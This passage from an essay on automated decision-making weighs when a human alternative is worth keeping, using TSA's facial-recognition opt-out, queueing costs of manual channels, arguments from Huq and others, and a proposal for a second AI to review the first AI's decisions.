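The board identified 97 complaints about the scans between May 2023 and February 2024, while TSA receives about 2,000 reports a day. The low count is poor evidence that passengers were satisfied, because TSA's complaint system had no category for facial recognition.

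A survey by the U.S. Travel Association and the research company Ipsos found far more support. Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics one thing most Americans agree on* reports that about 78% of travellers approved of TSA's use of biometrics, and only 4% said they were concerned about privacy when flying. The result is plausible, even though the travel industry benefits from faster queues. Travellers who like the scans may still want another option when a scan fails.

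None of these figures shows what share of all passengers decline the face scan, which TSA would need to know to staff the manual check properly. The opt-out still existed in late November 2026, when Miller wrote in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (2026) that people could almost certainly use it without major repercussions.

### How a little-used opt-out can wither

An opt-out can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Suppose an office spends $100,000 a year on training, forms and records to keep a manual process available, before handling any cases. That comes to $10 per person if 10,000 people use the process, but if only 500 do, it rises to $200 and the process becomes an obvious target for savings.

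Service can get worse even if the office cuts staff only in proportion to use. In this invented example, each manual case takes half an hour, and staff are busy 80% of the time throughout. The waits come from the Erlang C formula.

| People choosing a human per hour | Staff | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 5 | 17 minutes |
| 1.6 | 1 | 2 hours |

A small team is less likely to have somebody free when the next person arrives. As the wait grows, more people choose the machine, and at the next budget review the manager sees that use of the human team has fallen again. The manager may conclude that people prefer automation, although some only wanted to avoid a two-hour wait.

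The airport survey offers some evidence for parts of this process. At San Francisco in September 2024, an officer who lacked the right tool for the manual check sent a passenger who had opted out to a colleague. The colleague didn't have it either, and the passenger waited about ten minutes while staff fetched one. Thirty respondents mentioned time pressure, and some of them would have opted out if they had not feared missing a flight. Buolamwini and colleagues did not measure whether such delays had reduced use of the opt-out over time, so the full spiral remains a prediction.

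The opt-out also depends on a policy that TSA can change. The agency opposed an amendment that would have written the opt-out into law, according to *TSA fought proposal to require facial recognition opt-outs at airports*. Merkley said the negotiations had convinced him that TSA wanted to make the scans mandatory. TSA responded that it expected biometrics to become "commonplace and widely accepted", which does not necessarily mean it plans to end the opt-out.

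*TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) reported in September 2026 that TSA was introducing biometric gates. If the gates replace officers who check documents, TSA will have to staff the manual check separately.

### When the human has to be there anyway

There is less cause for pessimism when an organisation needs the same human for another reason. Face-matching software sometimes fails to match a passenger to their own ID. The oversight board reported that this error was most common among West African travellers, at 0.21%. That rate was 9% higher than the average, so the average was about 0.19%.

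At an airport with 50,000 passengers a day, that would leave nearly 100 people a day the software wrongly failed to match. Old photos and poor lighting could raise the number. The airport can't turn them all away, so it needs officers who can check an ID by hand. If another 1% of passengers opted out and each manual check took an extra 30 seconds, the opt-out would add just over four hours of work a day across the airport. Checking those passengers' IDs would also give officers regular practice for when the cameras fail.

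Better software would weaken this argument. If the error rate fell by 90 percent, the airport would have fewer than ten failed matches a day, and a manager might keep a trained officer at only one checkpoint.

A lender has even less reason to keep a manual process. When its credit software can't reach a decision, the application can usually wait until the next day, whereas a passenger may have a plane to catch. The lender also needs someone who can judge a person's finances, which takes much longer to learn than comparing a face with a photo. An opt-out from automated lending is therefore more likely to weaken over time than one from a face scan.

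An organisation can reduce the cost by having one team handle opt-outs, appeals and spot checks. The team would have enough work to justify its size and enough variety to keep its skills, even if few people opted out.

### Whether a human alternative is worth keeping

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he considered several grounds for one, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and found none sufficient. He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which they could enforce in court. In statistics, calibration means that predictions match results. If software gives a group of borrowers a 10% chance of missing payments, about one in ten should miss some.

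Huq also warns that individual appeals can make a system less accurate. In Psyche, he imagines wealthy parents challenging low grades that their children deserved, and human reviewers wrongly raising them. Suppose software marks 1,000 students and gives 50 of them too low a grade. Two hundred students appeal, but only ten of them are among the 50. Reviewers correct eight of those ten but also raise 20 grades that were right, so the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 62.

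His remedy is to evaluate the tool as a whole and improve it. That would have suited Robodebt, where one faulty rule produced debts for hundreds of thousands of people, and correcting the debts one by one left the rule in place.

But a well-calibrated system can still be wrong about a particular person. Software might correctly predict that 95% of people whom a register lists as employed have a job. A man who is listed only because his old employer reported his holiday pay late is in the other 5%, and the system's average accuracy does not help him pay his rent. He would also struggle to prove poor calibration in court, because he would need data on thousands of other people. Huq's right would work best if a regulator or a claimants' organisation enforced it, but the man would still need someone to look at his file.

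Defenders of human decisions also value the chance to be heard. A person can explain something the form had no box for, and somebody has to listen and respond. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. They also think algorithms are not ready for the moral and emotional side of judging people, and may never be. Language models can now read a long personal letter and respond to its details, so the objection that automated decisions miss information is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024. Solove and Matsumi also acknowledge that human review is often done badly.

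Responsibility is a separate reason to have a person decide. A caseworker who refuses a benefit can be named, questioned and disciplined, while software can't face consequences for being wrong. This is a good argument for making someone answerable for each decision, but a weaker one for having that person make it. If a caseworker has no time to examine the files, putting their name on the decisions only gives the agency someone to blame, as Ben Green warned about human oversight in general.

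Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, also legal scholars, argue that in a democracy, certain judgements should come from someone who could be in the same position as the person judged. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day face a jury, and knowing this may make the juror more careful. Software will never stand trial or lose a benefit, so the argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine.

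The argument is most persuasive for criminal punishment and other decisions that express a community's judgement of a person. It is weaker where the decision-maker could trade places with the person affected only in theory, since a wealthy official may never need the benefit they refuse. It also gives little reason to have a human compare a face with a passport photo, which is a question of fact.

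The case for the airport opt-out rests mainly on privacy. In the Algorithmic Justice League's survey, 202 of the 420 respondents raised concerns about privacy or the handling of their data, and only 38 mentioned technical accuracy. A more accurate scanner would not address the more common concern. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General reported a "significant weakness" in how TSA's technology protects passengers' privacy, according to Cope and Ladun (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The details are classified, so passengers can't judge the risk, but they can avoid some of it by declining the scan.

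The Regulatory Review suggests that public demand for a human may fade as people get used to good automated decisions. Fewer people would then opt out, and the human channel would become harder to sustain for the minority who still need it. Low demand is a reason to make the channel smaller, but not necessarily to close it. The case for keeping it is strongest where a mistake would be severe and the system's records lack the evidence that could correct it.

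### A second AI as the reviewer

If few human reviewers remain, an organisation could have a second AI check the first one's decisions. The second AI would have no queue and could read every file in full, including those nobody appealed. In the unemployed man's case, it might notice that the payment was for holiday he had earned before his job ended, and flag the register entry as misleading. A human with 96 seconds per case could easily miss that.

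How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first AI. Suppose the first AI makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2,000 wrong. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 200 remain. But if half of the errors have a cause that both systems share, and the reviewer misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, 1,100 remain.

Two copies of one AI model tend to misread the same sentence, and models from different companies may do so too, since they may have learned from much of the same text. Both systems may also rely on the same inaccurate register. A second AI instructed to apply Robodebt's averaging rule would have confirmed the false debts, because the error was in the rule, not the arithmetic. To get a more independent check, an agency could use a different model, give it payslips as well as the register, and ask it whether the decision complies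 with the law instead of the agency's own formula.

The second AI can also help human reviewers with limited time choose which cases to examine. In the example with shared errors, it would correctly flag 900 decisions. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the 98,000 correct ones, reviewers would have 1,880 cases to examine instead of 100,000. They would still need to check a random sample of the decisions on which the two systems agreed, because those would include the shared errors.

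An AI reviewer would not satisfy California's appeal exception, which requires a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, or Colorado's law, which refers to human review. An agency could give software the technical ability to restore a payment, but if the appeal failed, the claimant would still have nobody to question or hold responsible.

One possible compromise is to let the second AI reverse a decision in the person's favour immediately, but have a human examine every case in which it would confirm a refusal. Norway's sickness benefit system already has caseworkers assess every refusal. Under this compromise, the unemployed man would get his money back without waiting for a caseworker. But the agency would have to accept responsibility for wrong payments, or some people would be approved quickly and then told months later to repay.
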